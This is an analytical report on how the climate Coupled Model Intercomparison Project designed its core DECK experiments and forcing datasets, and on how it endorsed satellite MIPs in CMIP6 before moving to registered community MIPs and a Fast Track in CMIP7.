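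The WGCM had reached a consensus on the four experiments before most of the centres' representatives arrived at Grainau. But the Panel had published a draft design early in 2014 and taken comments on it until mid-September, and at the meeting it asked the centres the main questions again, including whether the DECK should contain a scenario. In its summary of 21 modelling groups' plans, WCRP reports general agreement with the new structure. The Italian centre CMCC explicitly endorsed the list, and Germany's Max Planck Institute for Meteorology welcomed the separate historical run because it left room for updated forcings.

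The remaining arguments were about details that affected how much computing the experiments needed. Some participants asked whether the experiment that quadruples carbon dioxide should be one run of 150 years or several shorter ones. Others wanted the atmosphere-only run to begin in 1950 or even 1850. Eyring and colleagues settled on a single long run for the first, with optional short ones. They chose to start the atmosphere-only run in 1979 because earlier observations of the sea surface were less complete.

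### What CMIP7 added

For CMIP7, Dunne and colleagues expanded the DECK to eight experiments by bringing back the historical run and adding three short atmosphere-only simulations that measure radiative forcing.

These simulations provide careful measurements of each model's radiative forcing, which CMIP5 lacked. Without them, researchers could not easily tell how much of the spread in warming came from differences in forcing. In each new run, the centre fixes sea surface temperatures and sea ice at the model's own pre-industrial values for 30 years. One run is the baseline, a second quadruples carbon dioxide, and a third imposes all human influences at their 2021 levels. Because the ocean surface cannot warm, T in the equation stays close to zero, and the change in the energy imbalance gives F almost directly.

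Suppose a second invented model has a climate sensitivity of 3.7 degrees, compared with 3.1 for the first. If the new experiments give a forcing of 8.9 in the second model and 7.4 in the first, while λ is 1.2 in both, the difference in sensitivity comes from how the models calculate the effect of carbon dioxide on radiation. If the forcing is 7.4 in both, then λ must be about 1.0 in the second model, and its builders should look at clouds and other feedbacks. The run with all human influences is also useful because it includes aerosols, whose cooling effect differs widely between models.

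The added computing is modest. With the recommended longer run for quadrupled carbon dioxide, the run lengths in Dunne and colleagues total 1,155 simulated years, and 133 of those need only an atmosphere model, which takes less computing than a coupled one. The control run shrinks from 500 years to a minimum of 400, which offsets part of the increase. Centres may also now impose carbon dioxide emissions in the control and historical runs and let the model calculate the concentration, which is a harder test. In CMIP6, models that did so ended up between 15 parts per million too low and 20 too high by 2014.

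The return of the historical run fits poorly with the decision at Grainau, because its inputs still change with every phase, as do those of the new run with 2021 conditions. Dunne and colleagues justify including the historical run because it is important for judging a model against the observed record, but they say little about the earlier objection. The change is reasonable in practice, since every centre had to do the run anyway and most users probably cared little which list it was on. But it weakens the idea of a core that stays the same for decades. Anyone who compares historical runs from CMIP6 and CMIP7 will still need to check whether the model changed or only the inputs.

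### How compulsory the core is

The evidence is mixed on whether the Panel has relaxed the rule that all models must run the DECK. Eyring and colleagues call the DECK and the historical run "entry cards" that are "required from all models". In its guidance for CMIP7, CMIP writes that each participating model is "encouraged" to contribute the eight DECK experiments, which suggests a looser rule. But on the same page CMIP tells centres to perform "required DECK and MIP experiments", and Dunne and colleagues call the DECK mandatory throughout their paper.

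In CMIP6 the Panel could exempt a model from the required core runs if they were prohibitively expensive and there was a compelling scientific case for including the model, after consulting the chairs of the affected MIPs. The Panel could not stop anyone from running an experiment, and its main sanction was to withhold the CMIP6 name. Participants at Grainau noted that any centre could publish simulations through the Earth System Grid Federation, but that only those the Panel endorsed would carry that name.

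CMIP7's firmest conditions are administrative. A centre cannot publish data until it has registered its institution and model and supplied a basic description of the model, and its files must pass technical checks. CMIP's list of requirements does not make publication conditional on finishing the DECK, although Dunne and colleagues write of "mandatory DECK compliance" for submission to the archive. Most likely, the Panel expects every centre to complete the DECK but will tolerate some exceptions.

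A centre should repeat the core runs for each configuration of its model. Eyring and colleagues treat any change that could affect the results beyond random noise as a new configuration, including a finer grid or a different treatment of atmospheric chemistry. But the centres themselves decide whether a change qualifies, so a centre short of computing time has some incentive to describe a modified model as the old one. The Panel relies on good practice to prevent this.

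That incentive is stronger for centres with less computing time. At Grainau, the Max Planck Institute expected to simulate about 7,000 years for the whole of CMIP6, so the five required runs would take up a seventh of its total if it used a single configuration. At its target speed of about 20 simulated years a day, those runs would take 50 days one after another, not counting the preparatory run that lets the ocean settle. Norway's modelling group planned about 5,000 years for each of two model versions, and the required runs would take up a fifth of each. France's Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace (IPSL), by contrast, expected to simulate between 20,000 and 40,000 years.

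### Who supplies the common inputs

A common experiment also needs common input data. Dunne and colleagues list ten forcing datasets for the historical and atmosphere-only runs: emissions from human activity, emissions from fires, land use, greenhouse gas concentrations, volcanic aerosols, ozone, nitrogen deposition, sunlight, the optical properties of aerosols, and sea surface temperatures with sea ice. Which datasets a model needs depends on its design. A model that calculates its own ozone, for instance, doesn't need the ozone dataset.

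Research teams at various institutes supply the common inputs. In 2014, Steve Smith of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US was the main contact for historical emissions, and a group at Lawrence Livermore agreed to keep providing sea surface temperatures. When the meeting in Grainau ended, it was still unclear who would supply the value for the sun's output. For CMIP7, the European Space Agency's climate programme paid for the volcanic, greenhouse gas and ozone data, according to *CMIP*, a presentation that O'Rourke, the director of the Project Office, gave after a workshop in March 2026.

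Every model should use the same data so that researchers do not mistake differences in inputs for differences between models. However, centres may smooth the data or convert them to their own grid, and models that can simulate fires may calculate some fire emissions themselves. The Panel asks centres to document such departures. Eyring and colleagues leave uncertainty in the forcings to a specialised project, DAMIP.

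An error in a shared dataset affects every model that uses it, so comparing the models will not reveal it. The best protection is to have many people examine the data before the long simulations start. After Grainau, the suppliers had until the end of January 2015 to describe their datasets so that the centres could review them, and participants also wanted prototype files released early. For CMIP7, suppliers and users discuss problems publicly on GitHub. The Panel is also willing to leave out data it cannot trust. Many researchers wanted a dataset for fresh water entering the ocean from melting ice, but Dunne and colleagues made no formal recommendation because nobody had validated the candidates in time.

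### Regular updates and a mandate from the WMO

The centres cannot start their historical runs until they have every essential dataset. According to WCRP (2025), the Panel's co-chair told the JSC in May 2025 that the forcing data for the CMIP7 DECK had been delivered. Yet that October, Dunne and colleagues still described the ozone and nitrogen datasets as "to be determined". O'Rourke reported that all the data were available and in use by spring 2026.

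Data also go out of date. The CMIP6 historical period ended in 2014, so centres had to use forcings from future scenarios for later years. When a model's warming for 2015 to 2021 differed from observations, errors in the scenario's emissions could have caused part of the difference. CMIP7 extends the historical period only to 2021 because more recent estimates of short-lived pollutants, such as aerosols, are too uncertain. Without further updates, centres will again have to use scenarios for the years that follow.

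This is largely a problem of money and organisation. WCRP describes the suppliers as an "informal consortium". Dunne and colleagues write that the suppliers lack structural funding and depend on national grants with differing priorities. A research grant may pay for a new dataset and a paper about it, but it rarely pays for extending the same dataset every year. If a team loses its grant or its key scientist, CMIP has no contract that would let it demand the next update.

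CMIP held a workshop on regular delivery in October 2024 and has since made annual extensions of the historical forcings its first priority for more continuous operation. According to O'Rourke, this would need dedicated staff instead of in-kind contributions, a shift from research to operational timetables, and suitable governance. The Copernicus Climate Change Service planned to invite bids in April 2026 for work to support operational forcing data.

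CMIP also sought formal backing for the forcings. In May 2025 the JSC adopted an action to establish a mandate for them from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), and named the eightieth session of the WMO's Executive Council in connection with it. The stated purpose was to help obtain lasting funding. CMIP pointed to the WMO's annual-to-decadal climate forecast as a possible example to follow. A mandate would let an institute tell its national funder that producing a dataset was part of an agreed international service, which is a stronger argument than a request from a committee of scientists.

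The Executive Council met in June 2026, but it is unclear whether it granted the mandate. Even if it did, the WMO may have little money to offer. A speech to the council, published as WMO's *Eightieth session of the Executive Council (EC-80)* (2026), described a year of restructured posts and significant savings. A mandate would also raise questions the informal arrangement has avoided, such as who chooses between two competing datasets and who may replace a supplier that delivers late. CMIP told the JSC it wanted to discuss governance options for the consortium, so these matters were still open when it asked for the mandate.

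### Whether the core steers research

Requiring every centre to run the same experiments can influence what the centres build and when. Before CMIP6, the Panel spent two years consulting modelling centres and users of the data through special meetings and a survey. Some centres said that CMIP's separate phases had begun to distort how they developed models. A centre might, for example, freeze its model early to meet a CMIP deadline, or postpone a promising change because it would not be ready in time.

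The DECK was partly an answer to this complaint. Its experiments rarely change and centres run most of them anyway, so a centre can run the set whenever a new model version is ready. At Grainau, the Canadian group said it already documented each new version of its model with what were in effect in-house DECK experiments, and the Max Planck Institute said its model development relied strongly on the same kinds of run.

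The core experiments were not fully separate from CMIP's timetable, even at the start. When the Max Planck Institute presented its plans, a CMIP leader advised waiting for the new forcings before doing the historical run but said that the control and atmosphere-only runs could use the old ones. A co-chair of the Infrastructure Panel advised waiting for the final data even for the idealised experiments. Participants also acknowledged that CMIP remained closely tied to the IPCC's schedule. Dunne and colleagues later confirmed that centres were eager to finish all their CMIP6 simulations in time for the IPCC's sixth assessment, which added to the strain. A stable core cannot remove that pressure, which comes from the deadline and the prestige of appearing in the report.

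The DECK also gives some support to the complaint by Touzé-Peiffer and co-authors that CMIP favours the most complex models. Three of its four original experiments needed a coupled ocean, which excluded many simple models and some very detailed ones. A Japanese team planned to join two specialised projects with NICAM, a global model fine enough to represent systems of clouds, but could not run the DECK. The Panel's power to grant exemptions was meant for such cases, but having to ask for one still puts a team at a disadvantage.

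The core experiments partly answer the criticism from Touzé-Peiffer and co-authors. Quadrupling carbon dioxide is a deliberately simple test, and as the worked example shows, researchers can interpret the result with one line of algebra. The core also uses a limited share of most centres' computing time. The optional experiments, which are much more numerous, probably did more to crowd out other work in CMIP6, though centres could decline them. One of the ten criteria for endorsing a MIP was a connection to the DECK and the historical run, so the optional experiments also had to build on the core.

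The criteria also favour the status quo. An experiment can enter the DECK only after many centres run it routinely, but centres have less reason to run it until it is included. The ocean experiment that FIO wanted in 2014 is still not in the DECK, and the land experiment appears only in the optional Fast Track. The forcing experiments did enter the core, but it took about a decade. After researchers identified the gap in CMIP5, a specialised project developed a protocol, the Panel "strongly encouraged" every centre to run a small version in CMIP6, and the experiments joined the core in CMIP7. This is slow if the core lacks something important, but it gave the centres time to learn the method before the Panel asked all of them to use it.

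## How satellite projects were endorsed in CMIP6

Outside its core experiments, CMIP leaves questions about ice sheets, volcanic eruptions or future emissions to satellite MIPs, which are specialised projects with their own scientific committees. Before CMIP6, a growing number of them ran independently of CMIP. Eyring and colleagues write that these projects' data requirements were often inconsistent, and that it was difficult to tell how the models in one project related to those in another. For CMIP6, the CMIP Panel invited satellite MIPs to apply for endorsement. The Panel decided which projects became part of CMIP6, but successful applicants still ran their own projects. Because the optional experiments came in through these projects, endorsement was also the Panel's main way to control the size of CMIP6.

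### From the call to the published protocols

The Panel issued an open call for proposals in April 2014, while scientists were still commenting on CMIP6's draft design. WCRP's application form, *Application for CMIP6-Endorsed MIPs* (2014), followed in July. It described separate decisions on whether to endorse a project and which of its experiments to include, so a project could in principle be endorsed with none of its experiments included. The form also stated that the Panel would try to include fewer experiments than in CMIP5.

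By October the Panel had 22 applications. To run every experiment they proposed, a model would have had to simulate 44,617 years, including 26,607 for Tier 1, the highest-priority experiments. *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6)* (Eyring, Meehl and colleagues, 2014) reports these totals and the modelling centres' first estimates of what they could run, which came to about 300,000 years for two dozen models, or roughly 12,500 each. The average model could therefore have run less than half of Tier 1, even if it ran nothing else.

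At the WGCM's meeting in Grainau that month, participants decided that choosing projects experiment by experiment was too fine-grained. They agreed on one list of ten criteria covering both a project and its experiments, which a WGCM co-chair presented as "commandments". The remaining steps followed a timetable.

1. Applicants revised their proposals and removed overlaps by the end of November 2014. WCRP's *Overview of MIPs that have applied for CMIP6 Endorsement* (2014) lists 26 applications at this stage.
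2. The WGCM, WCRP's core projects, the leaders of its priority research themes, the co-chairs of the MIPs and the modelling centres had until mid-January 2015 to comment.
3. WGCM members were to combine the comments into recommendations for each project by mid-February.
4. Applicants submitted final proposals around the end of March, and centres had until 22 April to make firm commitments.
5. The CMIP Panel and the WGCM's co-chairs made the decision. They had planned to finish by 30 April, but WCRP announced the result on 20 August.

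Each endorsed project then had to describe its experiments in a special issue of the journal *Geoscientific Model Development*. These papers define CMIP6 in detail, and centres use them to prepare their runs. The submission deadline moved from December 2015 to the end of March 2016, so the journal's referees saw the designs months after the Panel had endorsed the projects and the centres had promised to take part. The referees could still catch an unclear instruction, but it was late to object to an entire project.

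### What the ten criteria prevented

The requirements below paraphrase the list that Eyring and colleagues published.

| No. | Requirement | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project addresses at least one of CMIP6's three science questions | A phase with no common purpose |
| 2 | It connects to the DECK and the historical run | Results that researchers cannot relate to a model's basic behaviour |
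| 3 | It adopts CMIP's data standards | Output that common software cannot read |
| 4 | Its experiments are ranked in tiers, well defined, useful across several models, and do not overlap with others in CMIP6 | Unranked wish lists and duplicate runs |
| 5 | More than one modelling group has already performed each Tier 1 experiment, unless it differs only slightly from an established one | Design faults that come to light after many centres have run the experiment |
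| 6 | About eight centres commit to all Tier 1 experiments and to the output needed to answer at least one of the project's questions | Comparisons with too few models |
| 7 | An analysis plan covers all the experiments and any relevant observations | Simulations that nobody studies |
| 8 | The applicants have completed the questionnaire | Decisions based on missing information |
| 9 | The project contributes a paper on its design to the special issue | Vague or unpublished instructions |
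| 10 | The project considers writing up its results with the modelling groups | Centres doing the work without credit |

Some of these criteria were easy to satisfy. The three science questions concern how the Earth system responds to forcing, where models' systematic errors come from, and how to assess future climate change. Any serious climate modelling project probably addresses at least one of them. Of the 21 December applications that proposed new experiments, 16 listed the first question as their most important. Under the tenth criterion, a project need only consider sharing authorship. Five other December applications were for "diagnostic" projects, which mainly request extra output from other projects' runs and had to meet only the criteria that do not concern experiments.

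The ban on overlap was more demanding. Two projects can easily propose almost the same simulation with slightly different inputs. If both versions are accepted, each centre has to run both, and researchers cannot combine the results. At Grainau, Norway's modelling group asked three projects to harmonise their experiments: AerChemMIP, on aerosols and atmospheric chemistry; DAMIP, on the causes of observed climate change; and RFMIP, on radiative forcing. Other participants wanted OCMIP6, a project on ocean chemistry and biology, to coordinate with OMIP, the general ocean project. The centres had found it easier to repeat one experiment several times than to set up several different ones, so removing a near-duplicate could save staff time as well as computing.

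The fifth criterion, the prior-trial rule, is meant to keep centres from wasting effort on experiments they cannot run. An instruction that seems clear to its author may be impossible to follow in a model with a different structure, and it is better to find this out with two models than with fifteen. A successful trial by a second group also shows that someone besides the inventor can run the experiment. The July form required trials by at least two groups for every experiment, but the October version applies only to Tier 1 and exempts small variations on established runs. For example, one of AerChemMIP's proposed experiments repeats the historical run from 1850 but keeps emissions of certain short-lived pollutants at their 1850 level. It would probably have qualified for the exemption, because it changes one group of inputs in a simulation that every centre already knows how to run.

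### Eight centres and all of Tier 1

Under the July form, projects needed "a sufficient number" of participating groups. A proposal at Grainau put that number at about eight. More than 30 groups eventually planned to take part in CMIP6, so a project could qualify with the support of around a quarter of them.

Requiring each of those centres to run all of Tier 1 matters as much as the number of centres. For example, a project might compare a run that includes volcanic eruptions with one that leaves them out. If four centres did only the first run and four others did only the second, the project would have eight participants, but nobody could calculate the effect of the eruptions in any single model. Eyring and colleagues hoped the new structure would reduce this kind of fragmented participation.

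The rule had a loophole for projects with several science questions. The Tier 1 experiments in PMIP, the palaeoclimate project, were computationally demanding and unrelated to one another, so it made little sense to require all of them from a centre interested in one past climate. Participants at Grainau therefore agreed that a centre could commit to the experiments for a single question. A project with three questions could then reach the threshold of eight centres with only two or three models for each question. CMIP's later participation guide is stricter and requires centres to provide results from all Tier 1 experiments for each MIP they join. Applicants may have relied on the looser version in 2015, but I know of no project that needed it to reach the threshold.

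Applicants also had an incentive to make Tier 1 small, since a shorter list attracts more centres. Participants at Grainau said that any cut in the number of simulations needed a scientific justification and should not become a way of winning endorsement. A project that repeats each experiment too few times may need little enough computing to attract eight centres but still fail to separate its signal from random weather.

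### Four proposals that needed work

Participants in the discussion at Grainau identified several weak applications. Two had clear aims but little support from the centres, while others had enough support but were too demanding.

FAFMIP imposes the same changes in heat, fresh water and wind on the oceans of different models, mainly to study sea-level rise. Participants called it very promising and liked its compact design. But in WCRP's summaries of the centres' plans, no centre named FAFMIP as a project it intended to join, and the Beijing Climate Center ruled it out. WCRP suggests this was because the idea was new and unfamiliar. A year later, ten centres had committed to it, according to *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6)* (Eyring, Meehl and colleagues, 2015), and the Panel had endorsed it.

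The timetable probably helped, because FAFMIP's leaders had about six months to approach centres before the April deadline, and the WGCM had urged applicants to make their case directly. FAFMIP also had little competition on its subject. Of the December applications with new experiments, only FAFMIP and OMIP ranked regional sea-level rise first among WCRP's research themes.

The other unpopular proposal, nonlinMIP, was meant to test whether the climate's response to carbon dioxide depends on how much the climate has already changed. Participants had few complaints about the design, but the project was missing from the list of applications by December 2014 and was never endorsed under its own name.

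Although nonlinMIP lost its place as a separate project, its subject survived. The Met Office poster *Cloud Feedback Model Inter-comparison Project CFMIP3/CMIP6* includes non-linear change among the aims of CFMIP, the endorsed cloud project. In November 2016, *Geoscientific Model Development* published the nonlinMIP protocol as *nonlinMIP contribution to CMIP6*. CFMIP most likely took over at least part of the proposal, which was a sensible outcome if the aim was to get the experiments done.

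GeoMIP studies proposals to cool the planet deliberately, for instance by reflecting sunlight. Participants at Grainau said it lacked clear priorities, had novel elements that raised questions, and was too ambitious. The Panel endorsed it after revision. Ten centres had committed by October 2015, tying it with FAFMIP for the fewest in the table. That month Olivier Boucher presented the revised design and preliminary results at EMBRACE's *Workshop on CMIP5 Model Analysis and Scientific Plans for CMIP6* (2015), so some groups had evidently begun to try the experiments.

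AerChemMIP received similar criticism for its priorities and ambition, but it started with much more support. At least six groups at Grainau said they planned or hoped to join it, and two established research communities, on aerosols and atmospheric chemistry, had combined their plans in it. Its December application arranged Tier 1 around three questions: how past emissions of short-lived pollutants and ozone-depleting chemicals had affected the climate, how future policies would change those pollutants, and how the long-lived greenhouse gases had contributed. This made it easier for centres to see what each run was for. Thirteen centres committed, and the Panel endorsed the project.

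WCRP's report had put VolMIP, on volcanic eruptions, and LUMIP, on land use, in the same group as GeoMIP and AerChemMIP. The Panel endorsed both, VolMIP with 11 centres and LUMIP with 13. The procedure was evidently good at repairing proposals that asked for too much. It had mixed results with the two unpopular proposals, as one found its centres and the other had to find a host.

### How many proposals failed

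Successive lists of applications show where projects dropped out.

| List | Projects | Joined since the previous list | Left since the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 22 | – | – |
| December 2014 | 26 | CORDEX, DynVar, ENSOMIP, OMIP, SIMIP, SolarMIP, VIAAB | JCOMM, nonlinMIP, SensMIP |
| April 2015 | 23 | none | ENSOMIP, GDDEX, OCMIP6 |
| August 2015 (endorsed) | 21 | none | PDRMIP, SolarMIP |
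| Later list of endorsed projects | 23 | CDRMIP, PAMIP | none |

Of the 29 projects on at least one of the first three lists, eight were not endorsed under their own names, but few of the eight were refused. The Panel's chair explained at Grainau that JCOMM, a project on ocean waves, would not apply because its model was not mature enough. According to the April list, reproduced in a document from AerChemMIP, ENSOMIP and GDDEX had withdrawn, and OCMIP6 had merged with OMIP, much as participants at Grainau had recommended.

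That leaves PDRMIP, on rainfall, and SolarMIP, on the sun, as the only two final proposals missing from the endorsed list. WCRP announced the decision without explaining their absence. A conference poster from that April, *The CMIP6 Data Request*, said that endorsement would depend on how many centres committed to taking part, so the most obvious possible reason is that too few did. Overlap with other projects is another possibility. Participants at Grainau had suggested that PDRMIP share experiments with AerChemMIP, and CFMIP had solar experiments in its own second tier. The Grainau participants had also found important information missing from PDRMIP's application. WCRP's general catalogue of MIPs includes a solar project called SolMIP, which may be SolarMIP continuing outside CMIP6.

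The Panel therefore refused at most two projects in the final round, about one in eleven. This figure understates how selective the process was, because weak proposals could change, merge or withdraw during the ten months between Grainau and the decision, and several did.

Sources give either 21 or 23 endorsed projects for CMIP6 because their counts date from different times. The Panel endorsed 21 in August 2015, and the overview paper by Eyring and colleagues gives that number. WCRP had already said that it would consider further proposals from October 2015. WCRP's *Overview CMIP6-Endorsed MIPs* now lists 23, including CDRMIP, which covers removing carbon dioxide from the air, and PAMIP, which covers the unusually strong warming near the poles. CDRMIP could hardly have met the first deadline, since its organisers planned to present draft experiments in July 2015 and finish the specifications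 that September, according to its launch announcement.

WCRP's updated web page, *Overview CMIP6 Experimental Design and Organization*, describes the 2016 overview paper as an introduction to 23 endorsed projects, but the paper covers only 21. The 23 final proposals of April 2015 differ from the 23 endorsed projects because they include PDRMIP and SolarMIP but neither of the two projects added later.

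### What a project gained

Endorsement gave a project the CMIP6 name, which the Panel withheld from other simulations in the shared archive. Endorsement also let the project make full use of the archive's infrastructure and add its variables to the common list of output that centres saved.

In return for endorsement, a project had to follow CMIP's technical rules. This benefited the modelling centres most, because they could prepare all their output in the same way however many projects they joined. Each project kept its own committee, which designed the experiments and managed the research.

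The Panel had no computing time or money to give, so its endorsement was valuable mainly because it helped people find both elsewhere. The WGCM planned to ask the leaders of WCRP's research themes which experiments mattered most to them, and hoped that centres could use the answers when applying for support. At Grainau, NASA's modelling group said that CMIP's science questions helped it promote the work within the agency. A centre with a limited budget also has good reason to prefer an experiment that ten others will run, since its results are more useful when researchers can compare them with others.

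Nobody could enforce a centre's commitment to take part in a project. CMIP keeps a table of the projects that each CMIP6 model was intended to join and those it joined. The Australian model ACCESS-CM2 was due to take part in OMIP and the sea-ice project SIMIP, but the table lists neither under its actual participation. It does list AerChemMIP, which was not in the original plan. The eight-centre rule measured interest as of April 2015, so some of the datasets could turn out smaller or larger than the count suggested.

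### Conflicts of interest in the review

The applicants reviewed one another's proposals while competing for computing time at the same centres. Participants at Grainau raised this problem and asked for transparency and objective criteria.

The ten criteria met part of this demand. Anyone can count the centres that have committed to a project or check whether it has filled in the questionnaire. Deciding whether two experiments overlap, or whether one is useful across several models, takes more judgement, and a rival's judgement could easily be biased. WCRP also brought in reviewers from its core projects and research themes, and it published the applications so outsiders could see what each project had proposed.

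The criteria did less to address conflicts of interest among the people who made the decision. At least three of these seven people, who included the WGCM's two co-chairs, had ties to applicants. Veronika Eyring, who chaired the Panel, sat on AerChemMIP's steering committee. *ScenarioMIP and CMIP6* (O'Neill, 2015) lists both Eyring and the Panel member Gerald Meehl as members of ScenarioMIP. Sandrine Bony, a co-chair of the WGCM, presented CFMIP's plans at the October 2015 workshop. Claudia Tebaldi and Detlef van Vuuren, who led ScenarioMIP, were not among the seven but belonged to the WGCM, whose members were to draw up the recommendations for each project. Neither the application forms nor the published timetable included an instruction for people with such ties to stand aside.

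There is no evidence that any of them acted improperly, and they had limited opportunity to do so. The projects just mentioned all had ample support, with 13 centres committed to AerChemMIP, 19 to CFMIP and 23 to ScenarioMIP, the most of any project. A biased Panel could not have invented those commitments. The Panel could influence the outcome more at an earlier stage, when reviewers advised applicants to merge, cut or redesign their experiments. That advice mattered more than the final vote, and a conflict of interest is also hardest for outsiders to notice at that stage.

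### The threshold and new ideas

Several participants doubted the threshold of eight centres. WCRP's report says the rationale for it was unclear, since the right number might depend on whether a project was exploratory or well established, and on what its statistics required. Some participants wanted a higher threshold for certain projects. The final criteria kept one approximate number for all projects and did not explain it. The report describes the criteria as mainly guidance, so the Panel could probably have accepted a project with seven centres.

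All 21 endorsed projects would have met a threshold of either nine or ten centres, because even the least popular had ten. The exact threshold may have mattered for PDRMIP and SolarMIP, whose final support is not on record, and for applicants who gave up before April.

A more serious worry was that the procedure rewarded popularity. One participant at Grainau proposed starting with the most popular projects. Others asked whether projects with clear goals but few participating centres, such as FAFMIP and nonlinMIP, could be endorsed. Participants discussed making scientific novelty a criterion, but it did not make the list. The prior-trial rule and the eight-centre rule both favour experiments that people already know. A scientist with a new idea had to persuade a second group to test it and then recruit about six more centres, without the endorsement that would have made it easier to persuade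 them.

Popularity is still a reasonable test for this kind of project. If a new experiment interests only two centres, they can run it and publish the results without CMIP's help. CMIP is useful when many models run the same experiment, and the centres pay for the simulations. FAFMIP also shows that an unfamiliar idea could win support within a year. But the test also discourages some proposals, which is hard to see because scientists never submit them or quietly drop them.

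The criteria applied to each project separately and set no limit on what all the projects together could request, a larger gap that the discussion at Grainau only partly addressed. The July form's aim of fewer experiments than CMIP5 does not appear in WCRP's November version. Revision reduced Tier 1 from 26,607 simulated years to about 19,000, but the total for all tiers fell only from 44,617 to about 41,000. The number of experiments rose from 169 in the October applications to 188 in the endorsed projects, compared with 37 in the whole of CMIP5.

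Even the reduced Tier 1 was far more than most centres could run, and nearly three times what the Max Planck Institute planned to simulate for all of CMIP6. IPSL, one of the best-equipped centres, wanted to spend no more than 30% of its simulated years on the DECK and Tier 1 together, or at most 12,000 years. The centres were free to choose, and a cap would have forced the Panel to rank good projects against one another, which would have involved conflicts of interest. WCRP's *Report of the nineteenth session of the Working Group on Coupled Modelling* (2016) describes the WGCM's next meeting, where participants discussed how many models each project would get. They recommended concentrating on completing the projects and left the details to the projects and the centres. The Panel has since stopped endorsing MIPs, as CMIP's *Model Intercomparison Projects (MIPs)* explains.

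## Why CMIP7 stopped endorsing projects

The Panel no longer decides which satellite projects belong to CMIP7. Scientists who want to compare models on some question can set up a community MIP, design its experiments themselves and start when they are ready. They may register it with CMIP. CMIP's *Consultation* (2024), a background paper for modelling centres, reports that 28 projects had been registered by February 2024. CMIP6 ended with 23 endorsed projects.

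Registration involves much less than endorsement did. A project's leaders submit a brief description of their plans, which helps others notice duplicate experiments or names already in use. They can also ask the Panel for comments or the Project Office for practical help. *CMIP summary from the week* (Hewitt, Dunne and colleagues, 2024) notes that this support depends on available staff and money. A community MIP can use CMIP's forcing data, file standards and archive, much as an endorsed project could. Dunne and colleagues also allow for looser ties, including with projects that use CMIP's protocols but otherwise run independently.

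In January 2024 the Panel published best-practice guidance for these projects. It covers much of what CMIP6's ten criteria covered, but only as advice. The prior-trial rule became a recommendation to prototype with at least one model, and the eight-centre threshold became a suggestion to contact centres early to secure enough commitments.

### The Panel's reasons

Dingley and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Having every project work to the same schedule added to the burden on centres, which had to produce large amounts of data, and made it harder for projects to take up scientific questions as they arose. The Panel based this on a survey of people who had worked with CMIP6, which drew 318 responses according to the CMIP International Project Office's *CMIP6 Community Survey Results*.

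Endorsing projects overloaded modelling centres even though most CMIP6 experiments were optional. Dunne and colleagues explain that each endorsed project made its own requests, which CMIP combined into one list to make them easier to follow. Centres then came to see the list as one monolithic demand. The IPCC's deadline added to the pressure, even for experiments that had little to do with its report.

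The survey is good evidence that centres felt overloaded, but weaker evidence for ending endorsement. WCRP's summary of the results lists both a lighter burden on centres and "no big structural change" among the wishes for CMIP7. The Panel could have kept the check for overlapping experiments by dropping the common deadline and reviewing proposals as they arrived, as it did with two late projects in CMIP6. Neither Dingley and colleagues nor Dunne and colleagues explain why it did not. One plausible reason is that endorsement makes an experiment look like something a centre ought to run, so a steady stream of endorsements would have produced the same long list of experiments.

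### How the Panel chose the Fast Track

The Panel still selects experiments. It now takes individual experiments from the community MIPs and includes them with the DECK in the Assessment Fast Track. Dunne and colleagues even call these simulations "endorsed".

The Strategic Ensemble Design task team drew up the first list in 2023. Ben Sanderson, of the Norwegian research centre CICERO, and Isla Simpson, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, co-led the team. All CMIP6 projects and registered MIPs could nominate experiments. The team presented its selection to the Core Panel in September. After further talks with the projects, the Panel sent a first version to modelling centres at the end of the year.

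The CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v1 survey analysis* (2024) covers replies from 25 centres. All of them planned to run the scenarios of future emissions, and between 11 and 19 planned to run each of the other experiments. Every experiment therefore attracted more than the eight centres that CMIP6 had required, though these centres were only expressing interest, while CMIP6 had required a commitment to a project's whole Tier 1. Nine centres said there were too many experiments, and nine said they lacked computing power or storage. Eight centres thought fewer than 3,000 simulated years would be realistic, nine chose 3,000 to 5,000, and seven chose 5,000 to 10,000.

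The Panel revised the list and began a second round in February 2024. This time 28 centres replied, and 27 planned to contribute on a timetable that required data by the end of 2026. The CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024) for modelling centres also shows that only eight wanted the Panel to cut the number of experiments. Eighteen opposed a cut, and 11 of those wanted continuing guidance instead. Several centres commented that they could choose for themselves which experiments to run.

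A parallel consultation, open to anyone, drew 42 responses, half from individuals and half from organisations. The CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024) for the open community reports that, of the 35 respondents who said whether any experiments were missing, 30 thought none were. The office complained of a poor response from WCRP's own core projects.

The two rounds changed a few items on the list but left most of it intact.

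| Proposal | Outcome | Reason or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Abruptly halving carbon dioxide | Added after the first round | Two MIPs supported it as a test of whether a model responds as strongly to cooling as to warming |
| A sudden pulse of carbon dioxide | Added for the second round, then dropped | The carbon-cycle project, C4MIP, withdrew it |
| Forest loss and a greener Sahel at fixed levels of warming (WhatIfMIP) | Left out | The Panel thought the design was not mature enough |
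| Ocean model run on its own (OMIP) | Left out | An input dataset had ended, and a new protocol would not be ready in time |
| Cooling the planet with stratospheric aerosols (GeoMIP) | Kept | One centre called it a "moral hazard"; CMIP cited its relevance to policy |
| Climate of 127,000 years ago (PMIP) | Kept | Two centres suggested removing it |
| Ice sheets, carbon dioxide removal and land use | Not added | Respondents to the open consultation asked for them |

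The Panel kept the PMIP experiment at 100 years despite a technical objection. One centre had tried the experiment and found that the change in maximum sea ice took several centuries to show clearly. The Panel had some justification, because the experiment is mainly about the loss of Arctic sea ice in summer, when the ice is near its minimum.

The Panel approved the selection at Hamburg in March 2024, and the WGCM endorsed it later that week. Ten MIPs supplied experiments. Running the complete set would take about 7,000 simulated years, more than most centres had called realistic. Hewitt and colleagues did not expect any centre to need all of it, and estimated that a typical minimal set would take around 4,000 years. By comparison, the Met Office alone had contributed 60,000 years to CMIP6.

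The WGCM's approval did not completely fix the list of experiments. The list had five scenarios of future emissions when the WGCM considered it in March, and six by July. The Panel had reserved a place for the scenarios and left their details to another committee, ScenarioMIP, which was still designing them.

### Timing as a criterion

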